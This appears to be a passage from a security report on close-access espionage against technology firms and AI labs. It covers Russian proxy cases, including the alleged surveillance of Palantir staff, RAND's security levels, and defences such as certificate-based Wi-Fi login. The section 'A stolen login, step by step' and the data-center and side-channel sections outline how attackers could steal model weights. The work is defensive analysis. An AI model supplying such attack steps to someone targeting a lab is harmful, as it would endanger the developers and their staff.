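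The first three digits of an IMSI identify the country that issued the SIM card, so Ukrainian cards would stand out among the thousands of German and American ones around Stuttgart, even if the operator didn't listen to any calls. Numbers that appear near the gate day after day probably belong to people who work or train on the base rather than to passing drivers. Soldiers with German SIM cards would have been harder to pick out.

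Russia could have estimated from the list alone how many Ukrainians were training there. According to prosecutors, the larger aim was to locate the Patriot batteries by finding the same phones again once the soldiers had returned to Ukraine. That would have required either a second set of equipment near the front or access to a Ukrainian phone company's records, and it would have worked only if the soldiers kept using the same SIM cards. It would have been much harder than compiling the list, and a ring in England couldn't have done it alone.

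British police arrested members of the ring in February 2023, before the ring could carry out the plan. The guilty pleas and verdicts establish that the group conspired to spy for Russia, but not that the IMSI catchers would have worked in Stuttgart or which Russian service would have received the data. No official source attributes the operation to Unit 26165.

Roussev and Marsalek's case also shows that running spies over a messaging app can leave a lot of evidence. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The police recovered many of them, and prosecutors could use them to explain the plans to the jury in the conspirators' own words. An officer who gives instructions in person leaves much less evidence. The link to Russia was also easier to argue in court because the ring's go-between was known by name, unlike the anonymous client in The Hague.

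British police see the ring as part of a trend. Dominic Murphy, who leads the Counter Terrorism Command in London, said his officers were finding more and more "proxies" working for foreign intelligence services. The Kremlin rejects such accusations.

### The couple in Latvia

On 28 June 2026 Latvia's State Security Service and its military intelligence service detained a couple, both Latvian citizens, on suspicion of collecting information for the GRU. One of them had allegedly scouted the army base at Ādaži, near Riga, and photographed it from a small private plane. According to the State Security Service's *VDD in cooperation with MIDD detain couple for espionage*, the pair also allegedly gathered information on the armed forces' air base, radar systems, movements of military aircraft, NATO allies in Latvia and support for Ukraine.

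Satellites can also photograph a base, but a pilot can choose the day and capture the sides of buildings as well as the roofs. Such pictures could show where antennas stand and which public roads have a clear view of them, which would help someone planning to intercept signals. The Latvian authorities don't allege that the photographs were meant for this. They say the couple also did work that could have supported Russian "reconnaissance-sabotage groups" in Latvia, so the photographs may have had nothing to do with hacking.

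Investigators searched three places in Riga and Ādaži and seized many data storage devices, documents and notes. When the State Security Service announced the case on 1 October, it was still analysing the material and the couple were in custody. The service stated the accusations as findings of its investigation, but no court has ruled on them. It blamed the GRU without naming a unit, and didn't say how the couple came to work for Russia or whether they were paid. They may have volunteered out of conviction, which would make them harder to find than someone who answers an advertisement on Telegram.

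Acting on information from military intelligence, the State Security Service opened a criminal case on 27 June, and officers detained the couple the next day. According to the public account, an intelligence service discovered the suspects, as in The Hague, rather than guards at the places they had been watching. A guard at Ādaži who noticed a small plane overhead would have had little reason to suspect the GRU.

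## Palo Alto, 2026: surveillance of a technology company's staff

US prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, of placing equipment near a target in Palo Alto, California, in 2026 for a hacker to operate remotely. They say he also photographed and followed a technology company's staff. None of the recruits in the Dutch, British or Latvian cases is accused of placing such equipment.

FBI agent Winston Wong set out the first allegations in an affidavit attached to *Criminal Complaint* (Wong, 2026). The authorities arrested D'iu on 30 October, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026). A grand jury indicted him on 17 November, and the Justice Department announced the case the next day. He faces four charges: conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General,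 interstate stalking, and fraud with identity documents. The first two charges cover 31 July to 8 October.

D'iu pleaded not guilty to all four charges on 24 November. The court kept him in custody and set the next hearing for 17 December, according to RIA Novosti's *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026). He faces up to 21 years in prison. No jury has heard the evidence yet, and Wong included only the facts needed to justify an arrest.

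None of the charges is for hacking or stealing secrets. The foreign-agent law covers anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without notifying the Attorney General. Prosecutors therefore don't need to prove that D'iu obtained anything, but they must link the Russian government to the people who directed him. Those people remain unidentified, as Quinn reports in *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*.

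The FBI attributes the operation to the Russian government but hasn't publicly linked it to the GRU. Wong describes how Russian intelligence services in general use criminals and "disposable agents", and singles out the FSB, Russia's principal security agency, for using criminal hackers.

The court papers don't name the company either. According to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026), Reuters and BBC News Russian identify it as Palantir, whose data analysis software the Pentagon and Ukraine use. Three people familiar with the investigation also identified Palantir to NBC News, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian agent charged in US with surveilling Palantir staff over Ukraine war*. Palantir has not commented, but there is little doubt that it is the company.

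### From Kamchatka to California

D'iu comes from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees* (2026) found that he had worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport. His mother told the BBC that he had trained as a lawyer and left home about a year earlier, saying he was going to work as a security guard. None of this suggests that he knew how to break into a network.

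Prosecutors say he accepted the work over Telegram, flew from Istanbul to Mexico City in June 2026, and crossed the US border illegally with the help of co-conspirators. He then bought laptops, phones, wireless equipment and remote access software on his handlers' instructions. Because he bought everything locally, he had no hacking equipment to explain at a border, and his laptops held no records of earlier operations, unlike the one the Dutch took from Serebriakov in 2018.

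The handlers paid D'iu $15,000 in cash on three occasions, according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026). Before each handover, he photographed the serial number of a dollar bill and sent them the picture. The courier checked the bill against the photograph, so they could recognize each other without exchanging names. Britain's National Crime Agency has seen couriers for Russian money-laundering networks use the same method. The handlers may have hired an existing criminal service to pay him, though the method alone doesn't prove it.

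### Laptops in the coffee shops

D'iu's first assignments were at a Starbucks and a Verve Coffee Roasters, both a short walk from Palantir's office. He was to identify the Palantir employees among the customers and photograph their laptop screens. Pictures the Justice Department released show screens at outdoor tables.

Photographing a screen requires no technical skill, and encryption doesn't protect against it because the text on a screen has already been decrypted. A photograph can capture a message or a document. Even one that shows nothing sensitive may reveal which email program or security software the company uses, which would help someone write a convincing phishing email.

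The next task was closer to what the GRU teams did. D'iu carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to "collect data from any Company employees in range", according to court documents that Martin quotes. The sessions lasted from a few minutes to three hours. Once, he left the laptop at a chosen place in the middle of the night and collected it later.

Accounts of what the handlers wanted differ slightly. The phrase Martin quotes suggests they wanted to intercept data from employees' own devices. Miller's *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* describes an attempt to reach "networks and employee information". The Insider infers that the handlers wanted remote access to employees' computers. They could have tried all of these from the same laptop, depending on where D'iu put it. On a café's Wi-Fi, they could have looked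 for other customers' computers and tried to trick them into sending passwords, as APT28 did in a hotel in 2016. Within range of the office, they could have recorded the company's wireless traffic or tried to log in to its Wi-Fi.

The night-time session may indicate an interest in the company's network, because few employees would have been around but the office's access points were presumably still transmitting. The handlers may also have chosen the hour simply because nobody would notice an unattended laptop.

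This arrangement resembles the Washington intrusion of 2022, except that D'iu's handlers could tell him to move the laptop to another table or another street. He didn't need to understand what they were doing with it, as long as he kept it switched on and connected to the internet.

### Whether the handlers obtained anything

If the affidavit is accurate, D'iu very likely set up the equipment. The affidavit describes specific sessions, and agents later found Wi-Fi equipment at his home. Martin reports that nothing in the court filings indicates whether the handlers obtained any employee data.

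A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told NBC News that the attempted breach was unsuccessful, and RIA Novosti cited a Bloomberg report that no confidential company information had leaked. But Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, and while its logs should show a login to its own network, they wouldn't show that somebody had recorded an employee's traffic at a café or photographed a screen.

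The photographs are the clearest thing D'iu is known to have collected. The Justice Department hasn't said whether any of them revealed anything valuable. On present evidence, the wireless part of the operation was a real attempt, but it had no known result.

### Employees' homes and cars

D'iu also received what the court documents call "target packages" on employees, including one executive. The packages contained home addresses, relatives' names, career histories and assessments of each person's "strengths and weaknesses". One of his tasks was to pose as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. All four addresses in the handlers' messages belonged to employees. Agents later found a notebook with ten handwritten addresses and linked at least five of them to employees' homes.

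So somebody had researched these people before D'iu went to their doors. A home address is often easy to find online but may be out of date, and a man carrying a bag of food can confirm it at the door in a minute. The notes on weaknesses would help someone recruit or blackmail an employee, but prosecutors haven't alleged that anyone approached an employee with an offer or a threat.

On 3 September D'iu followed a company employee as she drove from the Palo Alto office toward San Francisco. *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell 2026) describes how she took back roads and made irregular turns to lose his silver Lexus. He stayed behind her for nearly 30 miles, making illegal turns and running a red light. She called 911, and the dispatcher directed her to a police station in San Francisco's Mission district, where D'iu gave up.

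It's hard to see what intelligence purpose the chase served, since someone who wants to learn where a person lives or whom she meets should drop back once she notices him. D'iu may have been bad at following people. US officials called the operation an attempt at intimidation as well as spying, and the chase would certainly have frightened her. However, prosecutors have a legal reason to emphasize intimidation, because the stalking charge requires them to show an intent to harm, harass or intimidate.

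Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said the operation also involved "electronic tracking devices". Wong's affidavit uses the broader phrase "electronic surveillance devices", which could mean the laptop and Wi-Fi equipment. Martin and Maxwell list laptops and phones among the items from the search, but no GPS tracker. D'iu also wouldn't have needed to stay so close to the woman's car if he had hidden a tracker on it. He could still have used one on another car, but there is much less public detail about tracking devices than about his other tasks.

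### How the police found D'iu

The investigation began when the woman called 911. The police traced the Lexus, a rental car, and contacted D'iu using the driving licence he had shown to rent it. He told them he had followed the woman because he wanted to ask her on a date. Palantir gave the police security footage that showed the same car outside its office on the days before the chase. The footage may also show him trying to follow two other employees.

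The police didn't arrest him at that point. D'iu changed cars, bought a new SIM card and, on his handlers' orders, left for Reno, Nevada. He returned several weeks later to continue his assignments.

The handlers also had forged papers sent to D'iu from Kyrgyzstan, including a California identity card and a real US passport, stolen from a woman in New York and altered to carry his photograph. The name in the passport was "Hugo Landry Johns". He could have used these papers to check in to a hotel under another name. Martin reports that the FBI intercepted both documents, while Maxwell lists them among the items agents found at D'iu's home in East Palo Alto in October. Both accounts could be true if the agents inspected the package and then let it reach him.

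Investigators also found that D'iu had used accounts in his own name to search Google for the company, its employees' addresses and ways to avoid US border checkpoints. When questioned, he said his handlers had told him he was working for "the Motherland". That is evidence of what they told him, but they could have said it no matter who they worked for.

As far as is publicly known, neither the laptop nor the Wi-Fi equipment gave D'iu away. According to NBC News, an employee noticed and reported his unusual behaviour, but that employee was probably the woman he chased. If his handlers had asked him only to sit in cafés and leave a laptop running, he might have continued for much longer.

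### Compared with the officer teams

The GRU officers in The Hague were specialists who could assemble their own equipment and change their approach on the spot. D'iu apparently only had to be there. This arrangement is a weakness if the laptop needs a different antenna or stops working, but it lets a service use its few skilled hackers in many places without sending them abroad.

D'iu rented a car in his own name, as did two of the officers, but he drew more attention to himself. He ran a red light while chasing a frightened woman toward a police station, whereas the officers parked quietly and hid their antenna under a jacket.

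D'iu had no diplomatic passport and no embassy official to meet him, but his handlers spent at least $45,000 on him, arranged couriers and forged papers in several countries, and kept him working after the police had his name. This took far more money and effort than a teenager with a Wi-Fi sniffer would require. It also gave the operation more time. The charges against D'iu cover ten weeks, including his stay in Nevada, while the team in The Hague was caught three days after landing.

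The handlers brought him back from Nevada, which suggests that they valued the work more than his safety, probably because a recruit's arrest would do them little harm.

The aims also differ. In the known GRU operations, the officers mostly wanted access to an organization's network and saw employees as a way to get it, whereas several of D'iu's assignments were about the employees themselves. An earlier case in Wong's affidavit is more like these assignments. In February 2020, a Mexican citizen travelled to Miami to note the licence plate and parking place of an American's car for someone he believed to be a Russian official.

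### AI developers in the same region

The chase ended in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Their employees also drink coffee near the office, open laptops in public and drive home. D'iu allegedly worked only in cafés, on public roads and at people's front doors, where he needed no badge and a company's guards have no authority. In another recent case, the suspect apparently needed access to the building. International Business Times' *A Saudi National Allegedly Bugged OpenAI Conference Room. He's Facing Federal Charges* (2026) describes a listening device in the USB port of a television inside OpenAI's offices.

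Very little in D'iu's instructions was specific to Palantir. A service that can get someone across the border, pay him through couriers and control his laptop from abroad could send him to a different company. His handlers didn't need to know anything about AI to collect an engineer's home address.

According to the Justice Department, however, they told D'iu that they had chosen this company because it was supplying weapons used against Russia in Ukraine. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has publicly backed Ukraine, and in May 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said the company's technology supported strikes deep inside Russia. The Insider suggests that this may have made the company a target. D'iu flew to Mexico the following month, which fits that explanation, but he had left home well before the ministry's statement.

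Russia would have no such grievance against an AI developer that sells mainly to consumers and businesses, but it might against one whose models help Ukraine choose targets or plan operations. Handlers can tell a recruit whatever will motivate him, so the talk of Ukraine doesn't rule out an interest in the company's technology. Still, the explanation fits the target well, and nothing public suggests that the handlers asked D'iu for source code or AI models.

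NBC News called the case the first known instance since the war began of a Russian spy operating in the United States against an American technology company. It makes a similar operation against an AI developer easier to imagine, but a single case is little basis for estimating how likely one is.

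## What someone near an AI lab or data center could reach

Someone nearby can reach a Wi-Fi network, a laptop or a conversation, but needs several more steps to get from there to the model weights, which are usually an AI developer's most valuable possession. The American research organization RAND (2024) described many of those steps in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the first detailed public study of how an attacker might steal weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

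### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five levels by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that could probably stop such an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work from model weights to research methods and keeps the same attacker levels.

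| Level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Some added measures that matter against someone nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor authentication |
| 2 | Capable individual hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, separate guest network, guarded data centers |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Individual network logins, sweeps for hidden devices, restricted software for using the weights |
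| 4 | Most operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | No personal devices near the weights, protection against eavesdropping, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

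The GRU team in The Hague is hard to place in this scheme. The operation probably cost far less than $1 million, but the team's diplomatic passports and embassy support are the kind of state resources that RAND places at level 4. RAND also warns against judging a state's abilities by the price of one attack, because the state has already paid for the training and tools and can use them again. A lab could therefore face a well-funded intelligence service even when the operation against it costs little.

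RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. Being nearby matters most in the categories for interception and physical access to equipment, which include stray signals, wiretaps, a USB stick in a parking lot and an armed break-in. RAND mentions rogue access points only as an example under planted devices and has no separate entry for joining an office's Wi-Fi from the street. The 2022 intrusion in Washington, which became public later in 2024, would fit best under RAND's heading for alternative, less secure ways to log in.

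RAND foresaw the use of proxies. It writes that where a building or device is easy to reach, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals and take almost no risk.

### Later standards and the labs' commitments

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. The task force's preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and concentrates on preparations that take years, such as buildings and chips. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this doesn't mean either company has endorsed the draft.

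The draft describes a network with no outside connections, containing smaller isolated "weight enclaves" for the systems that handle the weights directly. Everyone who uses the network must sit in a hardened room with radio shielding, interlocking entrance doors and no wireless devices. The room can't have windows unless a safety code requires them. At least two specially vetted people must be present at all times. These rules also apply to remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, because terminals there can reach the same network as those in the data center.

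A narrower kind of SL5 facility may already be possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that only run trained models, with fixed software, restricted physical access and one-way data links. It says operators could build them with proven technology, and recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. Researchers who change their software every day could hardly work under those limits.

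Standards for ordinary AI data centers are at an earlier stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that they had no security standard of their own. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held a workshop in July with talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a data center framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST has also written its own draft guidance and accepted comments until 25 September. According to the legal summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft calls for encryption, strict control over who can log in, and "sometimes physical air-gapping", or keeping a system physically disconnected from other networks.

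The labs' own commitments give few details about physical security. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added data center physical security to a list of improvements in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, explaining that this mattered more as the company built its own data centers. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the list by 1 July 2027. The public version omits some details to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic has paid attention to office security for longer. NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the company's safety policy promised to sweep its offices for hidden devices.

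OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, continuous monitoring and detailed logs among the protections for unreleased weights. In a 2025 document about its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI says its security framework also covers physical infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, recommends RAND security levels SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. An outsider can't tell from any of these documents how well a particular office would withstand a hacker in the building next door.

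### The office

A hacker who joins a lab's office Wi-Fi gains more if the other systems trust devices that are already on the network. On an older network, file servers, internal websites and printers may accept almost any such device. The hacker can then search shared folders for passwords, attack outdated computers, and try to copy the organization's database of scrambled passwords, as the GRU's hackers did in Washington. In a "zero trust" network, each service checks the user and the device again, so being on the Wi-Fi gives a hacker little more access than being on the internet. RAND includes zero trust at every security level, with stricter forms at higher levels.

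A staff laptop is often more useful than a place on the network. Its owner is usually logged in to several services, and the lab's systems already recognize the machine. The laptop also leaves the building. RAND recounts that the breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program that had been fixed more than two years earlier. Hackers can exploit such a flaw from anywhere, but someone nearby could also use a charging cable with a hidden chip, sold for about $180, to control the computer remotely. Disk encryption protects a laptop left in a hotel room only until someone learns the password, which a hidden camera in the room could record as it is typed.

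Few laptops should contain the weights. A speaker in the 2025 talk *Security* said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held them, but expected labs to keep weights only in data centers soon. RAND already requires this at SL2. With the weights only in data centers, a hacker in the office network needs an account that can use them, and must get them past any software, approvals and limits on outgoing data that the lab has put in the way.

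RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have such accounts. Some insisted weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. The number matters for close access because each additional person has a laptop, a home and travel plans that someone could study. RAND suggests a compromise in which more people can use the weights, but only through software that runs the model and makes the weights hard to copy.

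Other secrets are much easier to carry out of an office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Because of these insights, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A written description of one valuable technique might take up four kilobytes. A large model's weights could plausibly take up two terabytes, 500 million times as much.

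Someone could learn such a technique from a conversation or a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added shoulder surfing and outside surveillance to RAND's list of attack routes, and they note that AI researchers also work at home, in shared offices and at conferences. Photographing laptops outside a café, as D'iu allegedly did in Palo Alto, could reveal a good research idea but not model weights. The photographer wouldn't need to understand the idea if someone else who saw the picture did.

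A lab that rents two floors of a city building has little control over the floors above and below, and its Wi-Fi probably reaches both. A visitor can also leave a small device behind a printer, where it may keep working after the visitor's badge has expired. If the device is plugged into a live network socket, it doesn't need Wi-Fi to connect to the office network, and its operator can reach it over a mobile connection. What it can reach still depends on whether the network accepts unknown equipment.

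### A stolen login, step by step

Suppose an engineer's job includes running a model with two terabytes of weights. The engineer uses the same username and password for the office Wi-Fi and the lab's internal services. While the engineer is on the way to lunch, their phone joins a rogue access point without checking its certificate and exposes the password.

If the lab checks nothing else, the hackers can join the real office Wi-Fi from a parked car and log in to the internal services. They read the lab's documentation to learn where the weights are and how engineers start a job. Encryption doesn't stop them, because the storage system decrypts the files for any account with permission to read them, including the engineer's.

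Copying two terabytes of weights over a 4G connection at 20 megabits a second would take more than nine days. Over a data center's internet line at 10 gigabits a second, it would take less than half an hour. The hackers would therefore prefer to use the car only to log in, then start a job inside the data center that sends the files directly to a server they have rented.

A device check, such as certificate-based login, would stop this version of the attack at the start because the hackers' laptop has no key from the lab. The attack becomes considerably harder, since the hackers now need control of the engineer's own laptop. They might get it through malicious software or by reaching the laptop while it is unlocked, which gives them a reason to target the engineer's hotel room. If they succeed, the login will appear to come from the right person on the right device.

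If copying weights also requires a colleague's approval, the hackers can submit a request from the engineer's laptop, but the colleague may ask what it is for. They have to deceive the colleague, take over a second account, tamper with a transfer that somebody has already approved, or find a flaw in the approval system. A flaw in the software that runs the model might also let them read the weights without requesting a copy.

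Taking over a second account may not be as hard as taking over the first. If the hackers had a one-in-ten chance with each engineer, their chance with both would be one in a hundred, but only if the two attempts were independent. One attack may compromise both engineers if they use the same model of laptop and the same hotel Wi-Fi. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two approvers to come from the most strictly vetted group of staff. They also suggest dividing a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone.

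Requiring more than one person to approve copying weights doesn't stop hackers who control an engineer's laptop from taking code, research notes and messages that the engineer can read without approval. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its protections for weights, but doesn't say publicly which actions require it.

### The data center

The equipment that the GRU took to The Hague would intercept little at most AI data centers. The servers communicate mainly over cables, and few people work in the building with phones and laptops. Outsiders also often have to stand or park farther away than they would at a city office. Close access to a data center is more likely to involve someone with a reason to go inside, or the building's own equipment.

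Contractors have reasons to be on site because they repair cooling systems, replace disks, and clean and guard the building. While a data center is under construction, they may greatly outnumber its permanent staff. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui and put devices on its computers to record keystrokes. At a data center in Chicago, robbers overpowered a guard and took servers, though they may have wanted only the hardware. It was the fourth break-in at that site in two years.

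A stolen disk is of little use if the lab has encrypted it and keeps the key elsewhere. A planted device could be more valuable, especially on the management network. Most servers contain a small extra computer that lets technicians restart the machine, watch its screen or reinstall its software remotely. The management network connects these controllers, and a hacker who gets control of one may be able to take over the server even when its main operating system is secure. The hacker would still have to get past whatever the lab does to protect weights while a model is running, when they usually have to be decrypted so the chips can calculate with them.

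"Confidential computing" is meant to provide that protection. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip and proves to other machines that it is running approved software before they send it any secrets. A hacker who controls the rest of the server should then see only encrypted weights. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to withstand. They also say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. A technician with tools and time could therefore be a danger even if the software works as intended.

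Cooling, power and doors also have control systems, which often need connections for outside maintenance companies. According to RAND, hackers got into the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning, and the breach exposed financial information about 110 million customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that such systems need more attention when the attacker is a state. A hacker who controlled the cooling could disrupt the site but couldn't reach the weights unless the cooling system's network also connected to the servers or to their administrators' computers.

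Each security camera is a small computer on the building's network, so an intruder may use it to reach other systems as well as to scout. RAND cites activists who got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada cameras and, at some of the affected companies, could also reach the internal network. A data center can keep its cameras on a separate network, but someone has to maintain that separation even when a technician wants a quick way to reach both.

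Even complete isolation is hard to maintain. Many secret government networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one of RAND's experts said that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, and it suspected that states were behind all of them.

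An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. If the hardware allows only one megabit a second to leave the weight enclave, two terabytes take 185 days, which gives the lab many chances to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would achieve little and seriously harm legitimate work. The SL5 draft would require staff to carry larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it impossible to train one model across several data centers.

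For most hackers, the easiest way into the data center is probably still through the office. Engineers work on its machines from their desks and from home, so a hacker who took over an engineer's account could reach the servers without getting past the fence. A model that the public can use also needs copies of its weights wherever the company runs it, sometimes in buildings that belong to a cloud provider, and a thief would need to steal only one copy.

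### Electromagnetic and acoustic leakage

Computers give off radio signals, sounds and small changes in power use that depend on the data they are processing. An attacker who measures these can sometimes work out the data. Many of the specialists RAND consulted thought stealing a full set of weights this way was infeasible because far too little information leaks. At an assumed 1,000 bits a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years to steal, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. Keys and passwords are therefore the more realistic target.

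Researchers have demonstrated many close-range attacks in laboratories. Some used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room, and in 2023 others identified passwords from the sound of typing recorded by a phone's microphone. Some demonstrations require malware already on the target computer. In one, malware made the computer's memory circuits transmit a Wi-Fi signal, which could carry data out of an isolated room but couldn't provide the initial access needed to install the malware.

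Intelligence services have used related methods in practice. RAND recounts that microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy picked up the sounds of a cipher machine. It also says the Soviet Union was using laser microphones, which detect conversations from a distance, as early as 1947. The US Navy warned in a 1988 manual that foreign governments continually tried to exploit stray signals from secure American systems. RAND describes such attacks on AI models as still at an early stage and gives no example of anyone using them to steal weights.

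The Foundation for American Innovation finds that, outside classified sites, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals. Thiergart and colleagues would require radio shielding and filtered power for all their hardened rooms. If a lab still lets staff open its most sensitive files on ordinary laptops in cafés, that is a more urgent problem than stray signals.

### How much priority close access deserves

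RAND's experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking but gave widely different answers about physical access, interception, suppliers and human sources. Some senior security specialists didn't know about certain tools that states use, or assumed those tools couldn't work. This supports the view that labs neglect close access. RAND also argues that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A state that can't get in over the internet can look for another way, as the GRU did when it sent teams abroad.

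The SL5 Task Force also argues that if a lab waits for proof that a state is attacking from nearby, it may be stuck for years with buildings designed for a weaker opponent. A lab can change its login rules in weeks, but it can't quickly add shielding to the walls of a finished data center or a missing security feature to a chip.

The opposing view is that remote hacking, insiders and suppliers offer easier ways in. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted at a 2025 workshop ranked human intelligence as the greatest concern. They thought even amateurs could make use of exposed passwords, configuration mistakes, social engineering, former employees and tampered software components. A disloyal engineer already has a badge, a trusted laptop and permission to use the model. A compromised supplier can give attackers access to many customers at once. In 2022 a criminal group got into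 the login provider Okta through one of its contractors and gained access to 366 companies.

Breach statistics weakly support the same conclusion. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported American data breaches, almost 12 percent of which had a physical element. The source may define "physical" differently from RAND, and very few of those attackers can have been intelligence services. Most of the state operations that the national security experts knew about had never become public, so the statistics provide little evidence of how a state would attack an AI lab.

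Specialists also disagree about whether the strictest measures are worth their cost. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Neither group has much reason to pay for hardened rooms. Anthropic has so far put other work first. When it built prototype environments for isolated research, it mostly tested how much they would reduce productivity, and says it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". Five months earlier the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

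On the theft of weights, the stronger case is for dealing with remote hackers, insiders and suppliers first. If a single stolen account can copy a model, a lab should fix that before it worries about stray radio signals, and the fix will also hinder a hacker in a parked car. Close access matters more after that, because the remaining ways in are more likely to involve a particular laptop or building. But a conversation in a restaurant can already give away a research method, however well the lab protects its weights.

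But some long-term work can't wait for that order. A company choosing a data center site or ordering chips this year has to decide now which physical attacks it wants them to resist in 2029.

### Russia's motives and the public record

Weights would be more useful to Russia than research methods, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power and sanctions have made advanced chips difficult for Russia to buy. Running a trained model is much cheaper. In 2024 RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. But Russia can already download capable published models, and can probably reach many commercial ones through intermediaries. A stolen model would add little unless it were considerably better than these or free of restrictions that matter to the thief.

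A hacking unit such as the GRU's Unit 26165 could use a stolen model for attacks without the developer's restrictions. The highest tier of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A developer would normally try to prevent customers from using such a model for attacks, and could close their accounts, but it would have no such control over a stolen copy.

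Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen research method is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Russia has fewer of these resources than the United States or China, but it could still use a method to improve a smaller model, or trade it to a country with more of them.

The GRU may also want to know what AI companies know about it, since its travelling teams mostly pursued people who were investigating Russia. Anthropic says it has already seen sophisticated attempts to misuse its models for espionage, and it is building a system to investigate such cases automatically. An intelligence service that uses commercial AI models for its own operations would have good reason to read the investigators' files, which might be on an ordinary office network with weaker protection than the model weights. A company's work for Ukraine or the Pentagon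 could also make it a target, as it reportedly did in the Palo Alto case.

A team could do all of this without operating in California. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, other developers have offices in Europe, and AI researchers meet at large conferences whose dates and venues are public long in advance. The known GRU teams preferred such places to the United States.

No public case involves a GRU close-access attempt on an AI developer. The operation in Palo Alto comes closest in method, but US authorities haven't publicly linked it to the GRU or to a search for model weights. The GRU could have tried elsewhere without anyone finding out or saying so.

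## Protective measures and which cases they would have stopped

Changing how staff log in to a company's Wi-Fi can deny a hacker in a parked car most of what they hope to gain. Walls, fences and guards also help, but they cost more and protect only the company's own buildings, so they would not have protected the people who worked from a hotel in Lausanne or a café in Palo Alto.

### Logins and device checks

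Certificate-based login makes stolen passwords useless on the Wi-Fi. It also protects staff near a rogue access point if administrators set the laptops to check the network's certificate and don't let users click past a warning.

The main drawback is the administrative work of issuing a key to every device, renewing it before it expires and cancelling it when a laptop disappears. Printers and televisions often can't store a key, so companies put them on a network with a shared password. Cisco, which makes network equipment, warns that a leak of such a password can endanger the whole company network as well as the Wi-Fi. A company that does this therefore has to make sure that devices on the printers' network can't reach anything valuable.

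A device check admits only company-managed laptops and may also require current software and an encrypted disk. It stops a stranger's laptop even if the stranger has a valid login, but it is weaker against a hacked company laptop.

TechTarget reports that Volexity suggested treating office Wi-Fi with the same care as a virtual private network. Certificates are more practical for this than a second factor for each login, because the laptop presents its certificate automatically. Laptops rejoin the Wi-Fi many times a day, and staff would soon tire of approving every connection.

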